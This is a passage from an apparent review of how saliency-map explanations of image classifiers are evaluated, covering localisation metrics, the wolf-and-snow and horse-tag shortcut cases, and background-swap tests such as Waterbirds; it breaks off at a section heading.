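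On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet50 network, RISE had an area under the curve of 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME and 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE also had the best scores with the VGG16 network.

The paper still reports pointing game results, "for the sake of completeness". With VGG16, RISE came first on VOC07, scoring 87.3 per cent against 80.0 for contrastive excitation backprop. With ResNet50 it came third, at 88.9 per cent against 90.6 for CAM, and it also trailed CAM on COCO (55.6 against 58.4). On ResNet50, then, RISE beat Grad-CAM at deletion but lost at pointing to CAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM. The two comparisons used different photographs and differently trained networks, so they are not a clean example of a reversal. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that pointing accuracy may not track the causal processes in a network.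 They added that it should be high for a good explanation if the classifier has learned to rely on objects, which fairly describes when the game is useful.

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), which introduced D-RISE, states that metrics based on human-drawn masks assume the model uses only the object. It adds that this assumption fails for a model it examines, and that a faithful map should highlight the context in that case. It still reports such metrics among its results and claims first place on them.

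### Ducks and water

Petsiuk and colleagues argued from examples. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) gave a proof in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, though they were studying how to find objects, not how to explain classifiers. Weakly supervised object localisation, which CAM made popular, means training a network on image labels alone and then using its maps to find the objects. They proved that the labels do not in general contain enough information for this.

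They treat a photograph as a set of patches, each of which shows one cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky. They then make a generous assumption. Each patch receives as its score the true probability that the image has the label "duck", given the cue in the patch. No network could learn better scores from labels. To recover the duck, one needs a threshold that every duck cue reaches and every background cue misses. Write $M^{\text{fg}}$ for a cue on the object and $M^{\text{bg}}$ for a cue in the background. Such a threshold exists exactly when

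$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid M^{\text{fg}})}{p(\text{duck}\mid M^{\text{bg}})} \ge 1$$

for every pair of cues. The proof is short. If the condition holds, the highest background score will serve as the threshold (the paper assumes continuous scores, so ties do not matter). Conversely, if some threshold works, every object cue lies above it and every background cue below, so the ratio cannot be less than 1.

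Their example compares feet with water. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}.$$

In typical duck photographs from the website Flickr, the lake fills far more of the picture than the feet do, which makes the first fraction small. Choe and colleagues mainly emphasize this difference in area, but the example also depends on other birds having webbed feet. If such feet appeared only on ducks, $p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})$ would be 1, and $p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})$ could not be higher.

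Suppose that 60 per cent of the webbed-foot patches in a collection come from duck pictures and the rest from geese and gulls, while 800 of its 1,000 water patches come from duck pictures because few people photograph an empty lake. If the score is the share of patches that come from duck pictures, feet score 0.60 and water 0.80, so any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. Adding pictures of empty lakes with another 400 water patches lowers the score for water to 800/1,400, or 0.57, which is below the score for feet. Choe and colleagues recommend this remedy and suggest, as an alternative, collecting pictures in which the feet take up more pixels than the lake.

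The result means that even a perfect saliency map of a perfectly trained classifier can rank the water above the duck's feet. IoU and the top-$n$ share penalise that ranking. The pointing game is less affected because it requires only that one duck cue, most likely the head, outrank everything in the background.

#### Thresholds and claimed progress

Published accuracy at the task had nevertheless risen steadily from CAM onwards, from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent on a standard dataset of 200 bird species and from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues re-ran CAM and five of its successors, giving each method the same small set of annotated images for tuning and 30 random settings to try. They scored the maps without relying on any fixed threshold.

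Averaged over three networks and three datasets, CAM scored 64.5. Its five successors scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower. A blob in the centre of every image scored 50.5. A simple network trained directly on the tuning images, only 5 to 25 per class, scored 72.3.

Choe and colleagues trace much of the apparent progress to the old way of scoring. Several newer methods spread their maps over more of the object, which can look like an improvement at a fixed threshold even when the best box obtainable from the map is no better. Some teams had also chosen thresholds or other settings by looking at test results. The usual score required a correct label as well as a correct box, so a better classifier could raise it without better maps. Hide-and-seek, one of the newer methods, improved classification by 2.8 points on average in the new tests, while localisation fell by 1.4.

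They also tested general saliency methods as object finders on Open Images, this time scoring the maps against outlines. Integrated Gradients scored 57.5, plain gradients 54.8, and SmoothGrad 44.4, which is below the centre blob's 46.7 on that dataset. Guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network, scored 54.2. Wang and colleagues list it among the methods whose maps seem insensitive to the network's weights, and Choe and colleagues suspect that it highlights edges in the picture rather than interpreting the decision. It resembles the outliner in the calculation above, and it scored within a point of plain gradients and almost ten points above SmoothGrad.

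Shaharabany and Wolf (2021), in *Learning a Weight Map for Weakly-Supervised Localization*, trained a second network to produce a mask for each photograph that preserved the classifier's output while letting through as little of the image as possible. Against bird outlines it scored 76.3, compared with 62.6 for CAM. But they had to stop the training early, because the mask at first covered the whole bird and then shrank to the parts that distinguish one species from another. In the three examples they print, the IoU with the annotator's box peaked between 0.85 and 0.95 and ended between 0.37 and 0.52, even though the later masks met the training objective better. Early stopping is sensible for finding birds, but it discards the map that is more informative about what the classifier needs.

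### Does the error cancel?

A common defence of localisation scores grants all this and replies that every method in a comparison faces the same classifier. If the classifier uses snow in some images, every method loses points there, and the ranking survives. The formula above shows when this is true. For two methods,

$$S_1 - S_2 = (a_1 - a_2) - \big[(a_1 - b_1) - (a_2 - b_2)\big]\,q.$$

Comparing two saliency methods on the same classifier cancels out the effect of the classifier's reliance on surroundings only if both methods respond equally strongly to the location of the evidence. But the comparison is meant to detect differences in that response.

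The reversal can also happen with a method less extreme than the outliner. To use illustrative numbers again, a sharp method might have hit rates of 0.95 and 0.05, while a blurry method whose peaks drift towards the middle of the frame, where the box usually is, might have 0.90 and 0.30. Both respond to the classifier, and the sharp one responds better, but the blurry one scores higher when $q$ exceeds 1/6.

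A random-weights check can rule out methods that ignore the network, such as the pure outliner. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one alongside their localisation test, and the maps of every method they evaluated changed substantially when they randomised the network's weights. However, the blurry method in the example would also pass this check.

Changing the network can also change how well a method localises. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) ran 13 methods on eight networks and reports that localisation "breaks by architecture, not uniformly". It calls the pointing game a soft, best-case test because a random point would land in the box 61 per cent of the time. When a method fails on one architecture, the method may be unsuited to it or the architecture may use different evidence, and the pointing score does not show which.

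*Ablation Path Saliency* acknowledges the same ambiguity in its own results. On 1,000 images from each dataset, its best variant scored 84.3 per cent on VOC07 and 49.3 on COCO, against 90.5 and 57.1 for Grad-CAM. It says the shortfall could be a basic limitation, an instability that better tuning would fix, or no deficiency at all. It argues that the method is faithful by construction, so the extra misses might show that it is more sensitive to erratic behaviour in the classifier. Finding out whether that explanation is right would take a test on the classifier itself.

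The defence is sound when $q$ is close to zero, which is roughly what Shaharabany and Wolf assume. They name reliance on context as a known problem but expect modern classifiers to be less prone to it, particularly when the classes look alike and appear in similar places. The assumption is reasonable for two species of gull, but weaker for a gull and a woodpecker, which are in the same bird dataset but appear against different backgrounds.

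*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rejects the scores as a measure, but first considers a better argument for them. Most saliency methods don't use human annotations, so when a map agrees with the annotations, the agreement presumably comes from the model. This argument has some force, but the agreement can also come from the photograph, as it does with an edge detector, or from the photographer's habit of putting the subject in the middle.

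An experiment on text shows how far a model can depart from human reasoning. Researchers trained a network to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then blanked out the questions. The network kept the same answer in 64.0 per cent of cases. A person asked to mark the important words would surely mark some in the question, but for many of those cases a faithful saliency map might mark few or none there.

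### Agreement with people as a standard

Others defend agreement with human judgement as a goal in its own right. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation is useful only if people can understand it, and that they can understand it only if it is plausible. A heatmap of scattered dots, for example, may be accurate but too hard to interpret to be useful.

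The snow map is a counterexample, at least for boxes. It lies entirely outside the annotator's box, yet it is easy to understand at a glance and useful because it is surprising. The framework treats high faithfulness as important for a useful explanation and does not propose plausibility as a substitute. That is a reason to measure both, but it does not justify inferring one from the other.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) rejects plausibility as an aim. It argues that people ask for an explanation to understand how the system decided, not to be persuaded that the decision was right, so a system built to be convincing works against them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations. Its output will sound right whatever the underlying model did. The paper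 suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a decision has legal consequences.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, reports a related criticism that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation. Such a check can still be useful if there is independent evidence that the maps are faithful, because their disagreement with the boxes then suggests a problem with the classifier. Without that evidence, the disagreement could come from either the classifier or the maps.

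Surveys disagree on whether localisation scores measure fidelity or plausibility. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) list the pointing game, IoU and the mass score as measures of fidelity, alongside deletion and insertion. They define fidelity as how far an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, and say that the pointing game and IoU quantify it through spatial alignment with ground-truth masks. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) classifies localisation metrics as measures of plausibility, which is whether an explanation matches what people would expect.

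The definitions support *Unifying VXAI*, since an annotator's mask does not depend on the network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had already made this point about all metrics that compare explanations with prior knowledge. Wan and colleagues also departed from their own list when they compared twelve CAM-type methods on bird photographs and measured fidelity by deletion alone.

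Papers from 2026 that discuss this tend to separate overlap with a human-drawn box from faithfulness to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that a method can have a perfect IoU and still be unfaithful. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) reports pointing scores as a measure of consistency with a prior that its researchers specified, and says they do not establish what the model causally relies on.

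### Unnatural images

With deletion and insertion, as with masking methods, the classifier may be reacting to the strangeness of the altered photograph. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) lists this among the known limits of tests that erase parts of an input. In the balloon example from *RISE*, the network responds to a shape that the test created.

Ju and colleagues go further. They conclude that a deletion test measures how closely two methods resemble each other and cannot show that either is correct, because the test itself measures importance by removing parts of the input and observing the output, as many saliency methods do. To show this, they scored three methods for explaining a classifier of film reviews and varied only how the test altered the text.

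| How the test alters the review | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pads out words rated unimportant | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Higher is better in every row. Leave-one-out deletes words, Marg considers likely replacements and HEDGE uses padding, and each scores best on the test that resembles it. The results in *RISE* are suspect for the same reason, since both the method and the deletion test darken parts of the photograph.

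Wang and colleagues describe remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a method by Hooker and colleagues that deletes the salient pixels from the training and validation images and trains a new network on what is left. Blanked pixels are then a normal part of the data rather than strange inputs. If the map was right, accuracy should fall sharply. Rong and colleagues objected that the shape of the blanked area can itself reveal the label. A wolf-shaped hole, for example, still suggests a wolf. ROAR can also mislead when the original classifier relied on a shortcut such as snow. If the map correctly marks the snow and the researchers remove it, the new network can learn to recognise the animal instead. Accuracy may then hardly change, which makes the correct map look wrong.

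Deletion and insertion still have an advantage over a box because they run the classifier. Their results change if the snow classifier is replaced with one that uses the animal. Researchers can also detect the dependence on the fill by repeating the test with black, grey and blurred pixels and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to classify brain tumours in scans, one in the ordinary way and one with an added penalty for inconsistent Grad-CAM maps when the scan is flipped or cropped. The penalty raised pointing accuracy from 27.2 to 36.0 per cent and the mass score from 11.2 to 18.0 per cent. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion got worse, from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test, which removes whole regions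 at a time, gave 0.57 for both networks. The differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between groups of patients, and the study used a single random seed. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting such disagreements between tests as they stand, and claim better localisation for the second network but no general gain in faithfulness.

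## Classifiers found to rely on snow, water and other surroundings

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a wolf classifier that relied on snow. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested whether people would notice the fault and whether LIME's saliency maps would help them. Other researchers have since used saliency maps to find similar but unintended faults, including a boat classifier that relied on water and a horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag.

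### The wolf and the husky

Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to features from an early layer of Google's existing Inception network, rather than training a deep network on the photographs. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled a photograph "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

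The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no maps. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the algorithm in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's maps and answered the same questions. Three evaluators independently read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might use.

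| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had already thought of the snow, presumably because both mistakes pointed to it, but all of them had other guesses too. No control group answered twice without seeing maps, so some of the change may come from a second look. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, but a rise from 12 to 25 students is large, and the students became much more certain that snow was the deciding factor.

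Ribeiro and colleagues say they planted the flaw: "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". Some retellings omit this. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) cites the case as an example of a model learning from an artefact, without mentioning that the artefact was deliberate. Because it was, the experiment is not evidence that classifiers trained on ordinary photo collections use snow to recognise wolves. Its advantage is that the experimenters knew roughly what a correct map should show. But a map shows only where the evidence is, so it can't distinguish snow from any other light background at the bottom of the picture, and the classifier treated both as signs of a wolf.

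The same paper describes a text classifier with a flaw that nobody had planted. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94.0 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent on these pages, which confirms the flaw without relying on LIME. After they removed many of the misleading words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the original held-out messages but rose to 69.0 per cent on the web pages.

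### Water under boats and a tag on horses

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) compared two image classifiers on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, looking for flaws that nobody had planted. One was a deep network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the VOC categories. The other was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that measures texture and edges in many small patches and summarises how they differ from a learned vocabulary of typical patches. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in which positive relevance is evidence for the label and negative relevance is evidence against it.

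For "boat", the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 70.9 per cent, not far below the deep network's 77.2. The difference was much larger for "sheep", at 49.6 against 74.0. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. Although the boat scores were close, the maps showed the deep network's relevance on the boats and the Fisher vector classifier's mostly on the water below them. Averaged over many boat pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was concentrated at the bottom of the frame. The 2019 study also reports that a boat could receive negative relevance where it hid part of the water, which would make the boat itself evidence against the label "boat".

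In 2016 Lapuschkin and colleagues predicted that this classifier would do much worse on boats out of the water, but they did not test it. In 2019 they tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane", while the deep network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat. The Fisher vector classifier's error agrees with the prediction, but this is only one photograph.

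The evidence for the horse case is stronger. The two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 80.5 and 81.6 per cent. In one horse picture, nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing.

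Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the finding by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's output hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a meadow, which the Fisher vector classifier labelled "horse" only after they pasted in the tag. These edits show that the tag determined the Fisher vector classifier's output in those pictures, whether or not LRP is reliable.

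The title of the 2019 paper refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to read small changes in the questioner's face and could not answer when he couldn't see it. Blocking his view was the same kind of intervention as removing the tag.

#### Sorting maps by machine

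Reading maps one at a time is slow, so in 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues also introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them automatically. It computes an LRP map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. A person then needs to look only at the groups. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures there were four:

- a horse with its rider
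- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
- the copyright tag in upright pictures
- the copyright tag in wide pictures.

Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a flaw in the deep network, the one of the two classifiers that had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so they had filled the borders of each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced a smooth blue band, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this flaw when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

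### The ratio of relevance outside to inside the box

A few striking maps do not show how much a classifier uses the surroundings in general. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore computed a ratio for each picture, using the dataset's bounding boxes:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}.$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the pixels inside and outside the box, and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. The numerator is the average relevance of the pixels outside the box, and the denominator is the average for those inside. They interpret a high ratio to mean that the classifier relies heavily on context, and a low ratio to mean that it relies mainly on the object.

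The earlier 10 by 10 wolf map had 60 units of saliency on the 30 cells inside the box and 40 units on the 70 cells outside. The average is 2 per cell inside and 0.57 outside, so $\mu$ is 0.29. A uniform map has a ratio of 1 whatever the size of the box, which is an advantage over the mass score. The 2019 version averages only over pixels with positive relevance, which changes the wolf map's ratio to 1/6, or 0.17, so the two versions are not interchangeable.

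These are some of the class averages from 2016:

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The boat result stands out and agrees with the maps that showed relevance on the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the Fisher vector classifier generally uses more context than the deep network. Its ratio is higher for 12 of the 20 classes, but the deep network has the higher ratio for the other eight, including chairs and sofas. In 2019 they explained that pieces of furniture often appear together in cluttered rooms, which makes it hard for either classifier to learn them separately.

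The ratio also does not reveal the two best-confirmed flaws. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio for horses is 0.40, and seven other classes have higher values. The tag is small and appears in only a fifth of the horse pictures, so averaging over all the pixels outside the box and then over all the pictures probably hides it. The deep network's ratio for aeroplanes is 0.09, the lowest value in either column, yet analysis with SpRAy later showed that the network used the borders for this class.

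Even when the ratio is low, a lot of the relevance can lie outside the box, because the area outside is usually larger. If a box covers 30 per cent of a picture and $\mu$ is 0.28, about 40 per cent of the relevance is outside.

#### The same box used the other way round

When every relevance value is positive or zero, the 2016 ratio contains the same information as the mass score. If $m$ is the mass score and $\beta$ is the fraction of the picture that the box covers, then

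$$\mu = \frac{1-m}{m}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

For the wolf map, $m = 0.60$ and $\beta = 0.30$, which again gives 0.29. Researchers who compare saliency methods would take the 40 per cent of saliency outside the box as an error in the map, because they assume that the classifier uses the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues assume that the map is faithful, so they take that saliency as a property of the classifier.

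Lapuschkin and colleagues supported their maps with a test similar to deletion. The Fisher vector classifier's score fell faster when they disturbed the most relevant regions first than when they disturbed regions in random order. This shows that the maps contain some information about the classifier, but doing better than random order is an easy test to pass. LRP also later failed Schulz and colleagues' random-weights check on another network, which is another reason not to take small differences in the ratio seriously.

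The ratio also depends on how the annotators drew the boxes, so a change in annotation can look like a change in the classifier. For example, relevance on the sky inside an aeroplane's box counts as relevance on the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues found higher ratios on ImageNet than on VOC and attributed the difference to the ImageNet boxes, many of which covered much less of the object.

### Scoring a correct snow map

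Dabkowski and Gal (2017) open *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* with a hypothetical case based on the wolf experiment. If "polar bear" is the only class whose pictures contain snow, a classifier could identify every polar bear by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. They suggest checking for this by testing the classifier on pictures of snow without bears and bears without snow, or by computing a saliency map. The rest of the paper develops a faster way to compute these maps. They evaluate their maps by object localisation, with the usual requirement of an IoU above 0.5 with an annotator's box.

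By that test, a correct map of their own polar-bear classifier would be an error. To see how badly such a map would score, suppose a classifier uses only the 40 snow cells outside the wolf's box in the 10 by 10 photograph. A correct map highlights those cells, peaks in one of them, and is zero everywhere else. The table compares its scores with those of a uniform map and a false map that highlights exactly the wolf's box.

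| Map | Pointing game | Mass score | Top-30 share | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map, snow only | Miss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform map | Points at the centre | 0.30 | 0.30 on average | 0.30 |
| False map, wolf's box only | Hit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correct map has the lowest possible score on all four measures, below a map that contains no information. In practice it might score slightly above zero, because a box includes some background. If five of the box's 30 cells were snow between the wolf's legs and the classifier used those too, the mass score would be about 0.11 and the IoU 0.07. Yet this is the most useful of the three maps for someone deciding whether to use the classifier. The classifier in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment was close to this extreme case, since it ignored the animal, and maps showing its reliance on snow changed the students' minds.

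Localisation errors on ImageNet show a related problem. Dabkowski and Gal reported an error of 36.9 per cent for their own method on the GoogLeNet network, and 46.3 per cent for a fixed central box covering half the picture. The worst method in their comparison was LRP, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to discover the copyright tag. The networks and the details of LRP differed between the studies, so the discovery doesn't show that LRP was faithful on GoogLeNet. But a team that chose its saliency method by this ranking would have rejected LRP before looking for flaws in its classifier.

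Dabkowski and Gal sometimes attribute poor localisation to the classifier's need for an object's surroundings. Their localisation error was higher with the older AlexNet than with ResNet-50 (39.8 against 36.7 per cent), and they suggest that AlexNet probably needs more of the surroundings to recognise an object. They give a similar explanation for maps of skis and bearskin hats that extend beyond the object. If they are right, some of the measured error comes from maps that correctly show what the classifier relies on.

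#### Cropping instead of comparing boxes

Dabkowski and Gal also proposed a score that runs the classifier. It cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, gives only that piece to the classifier, and computes

$$s = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p),$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the picture and $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives the label. Lower is better, so a good map leads to a small rectangle from which the classifier still recognises the class.

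When a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves, this score can correctly rank a map that highlights the snow above one that highlights the wolf. Suppose a strip of snow and a snow-free rectangle around the wolf each cover 30 per cent of the picture. If the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 on the strip and 0.1 on the rectangle, the snow map scores −1.10 and the wolf map 1.10, where lower is better. The score works less well when snow surrounds the wolf, because the smallest rectangle around the snow then also includes the wolf.

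On GoogLeNet, the annotators' boxes had the best (lowest) score, 0.284, followed by Dabkowski and Gal's maps at 0.318, the central box at 0.645 and the whole picture at 1.366. This is evidence in favour of boxes, since it comes from running the classifier. It suggests that the boxes usually contained good evidence for the label that GoogLeNet could use, but the network may still have used the surroundings when given the whole picture.

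Dabkowski and Gal train a second network to draw the maps from a photograph and a label. When they always supplied the correct label, this network learned to ignore it and mark whatever object dominated the picture. They stopped this by supplying a false label 30 per cent of the time and penalising any marked area in those cases. A score based on human-drawn boxes would hardly have revealed the problem on photographs with one large object. Dabkowski and Gal also acknowledge that the map-drawing network may have biases of its own.

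### Why a convincing map needs a separate check

People judged these maps by plausibility too, and believed them largely because the fault they suggested in the classifier made sense. Water is an obvious thing to confuse with a boat, and so is snow with a wolf. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that people can judge the quality of such maps intuitively, citing rail tracks for "train" and tableware for "dining table". If the boat maps had highlighted a random patch of sky, the same readers might well have blamed LRP rather than the classifier.

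The wolf experiment doesn't show whether people would recognise a false map, because every student saw maps of a classifier that did rely on snow. A false map would be one that highlighted snow for a classifier that didn't rely on it. Later user studies with planted backgrounds examined more directly how people respond to maps. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on text. They trained simple models that used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. This result doesn't establish how well LIME works on photographs.

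Some of the flaws described above have much more independent support than others. Edited photographs confirm that the horse classifier uses the tag, and changing the borders confirms that the deep network uses the padding. The evidence for the boat classifier's flaw is the maps and one shipwreck. The maps are also the main evidence about the hurdles in the horse pictures and the Fisher vector classifier's apparent use of the sky to recognise aeroplanes. These claims may well be true, but removing the hurdles or replacing the sky would test them better than looking at more heatmaps. All of these classifiers date from 2016 or earlier, so they provide little evidence of how often newer ones use the surroundings.

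Dabkowski and Gal mention an alternative that needs no saliency map, which is to test the classifier on snow without bears and bears without snow. Researchers later did this systematically with edited images, for example in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Such a test requires someone to suspect the background first, and nobody had suspected the copyright tag or the blue borders before the maps highlighted them.

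## Edited images that measure how much a classifier uses the background

Researchers can test whether a classifier uses the snow behind a wolf by replacing the snow, keeping the wolf and checking whether the label changes. Unlike a localisation score, the result doesn't depend on a saliency method, so it provides independent evidence about the classifier.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet photographs

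Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built such a test from ImageNet. They merged many of its labels into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, so random guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. They kept only photographs with exactly one annotated box, including 450 test photographs per class, and made seven altered versions of them:

- In two versions they covered the box, either with black or with copies of a strip of the surrounding background.
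- In two more they used GrabCut, a program that cuts out an object along its outline, and kept either the background with a black silhouette or the object on plain black.
- In the last three they pasted the cut-out object onto a background from another photograph. The new background came from the same class, from a random class or from the next class on the list.

Covering the box is a sound use of human annotation, because even a loose box hides the whole object along with some extra background. The method fails only if the annotators missed part of the object or a second animal, and Xiao and colleagues removed such test photographs by hand.

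Networks trained only on backgrounds were right about 40 to 50 per cent of the time, even on ordinary photographs. Backgrounds therefore contain plenty of information about the label, but this doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses it when the object is visible. Testing that requires networks trained on ordinary photographs. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of two such ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on photographs from the nine classes.

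| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only, with the box tiled over | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Gap between the last two rows | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The first network lost 13.9 points when its objects moved to other backgrounds from the same class, probably because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and odd compositions. It lost another 6.0 when the backgrounds came from random classes. Without the same-class version as a control, a reader would attribute the whole 19.9-point loss to the background. For other architectures, the gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds ranged up to 13.6 points after training on ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 after training on the nine classes.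 Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why training on ImageNet reduced the gap. Finer labels narrowed it by only 2.3 points, and more photographs of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

They also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the classifier give the background's label instead of the object's. This is a worst case because the search could try many backgrounds on each object and needed only one to work. The most effective insect background made a network label 52 per cent of the non-insect objects as insects. These results show how easily someone could mislead the classifier on purpose, but they don't measure how often ordinary photographs mislead it.

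Another of their figures is more relevant to users of bounding boxes. About 35 per cent of the test photographs required their background, meaning that the classifier was right about the whole photograph but wrong once the object was pasted onto a random background. This figure probably overstates reliance on the background, because it includes photographs that the classifier got wrong only because of the pasting.

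Xiao and colleagues then trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. It scored 15 per cent on backgrounds alone, barely better than guessing. On randomly mixed pictures, it was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on ordinary photographs. In the two examples they print, its saliency maps also highlight more of the object. These maps would probably score higher on localisation, even though the saliency method and the boxes are the same.

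### Birds on land and water

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) controlled how strongly the background predicted the label, rather than using the backgrounds that came with the photographs, as in ImageNet. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasted them onto scenes from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes showed oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes showed bamboo and broadleaf forests.

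In the training pictures of this dataset, called Waterbirds, 95 per cent of the waterbirds were on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

A ResNet-50 network trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent, but only 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average stayed high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each combination by its share of the training pictures, which is about 1 per cent for waterbirds on land. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the average was still 93.8 per cent, but accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7 per cent. The network must have been right about most birds on their usual backgrounds to reach that average,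 so the background usually decided the label in the worst combination.

*Perceptual Grouping* breaks the accuracy down into all four combinations for a different model, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP learns from photographs with captions, and it labels a new photograph by finding the closest match among short texts such as "a photo of a polar bear". These are the figures in per cent from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022):

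| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Landbird | 90.5 | 99.1 |

CLIP's accuracy fell by 18.2 points when waterbirds were moved to land and by 8.6 points when landbirds were moved to water. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images, without the 95 per cent correlation that Sagawa and colleagues built into their training pictures, so it must have picked up the association between birds and scenery elsewhere. Their network's 60.0 per cent result shows what can happen when a correlation is that strong, but not how often such correlations occur in ordinary photo collections.

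### White bears on snow and grass

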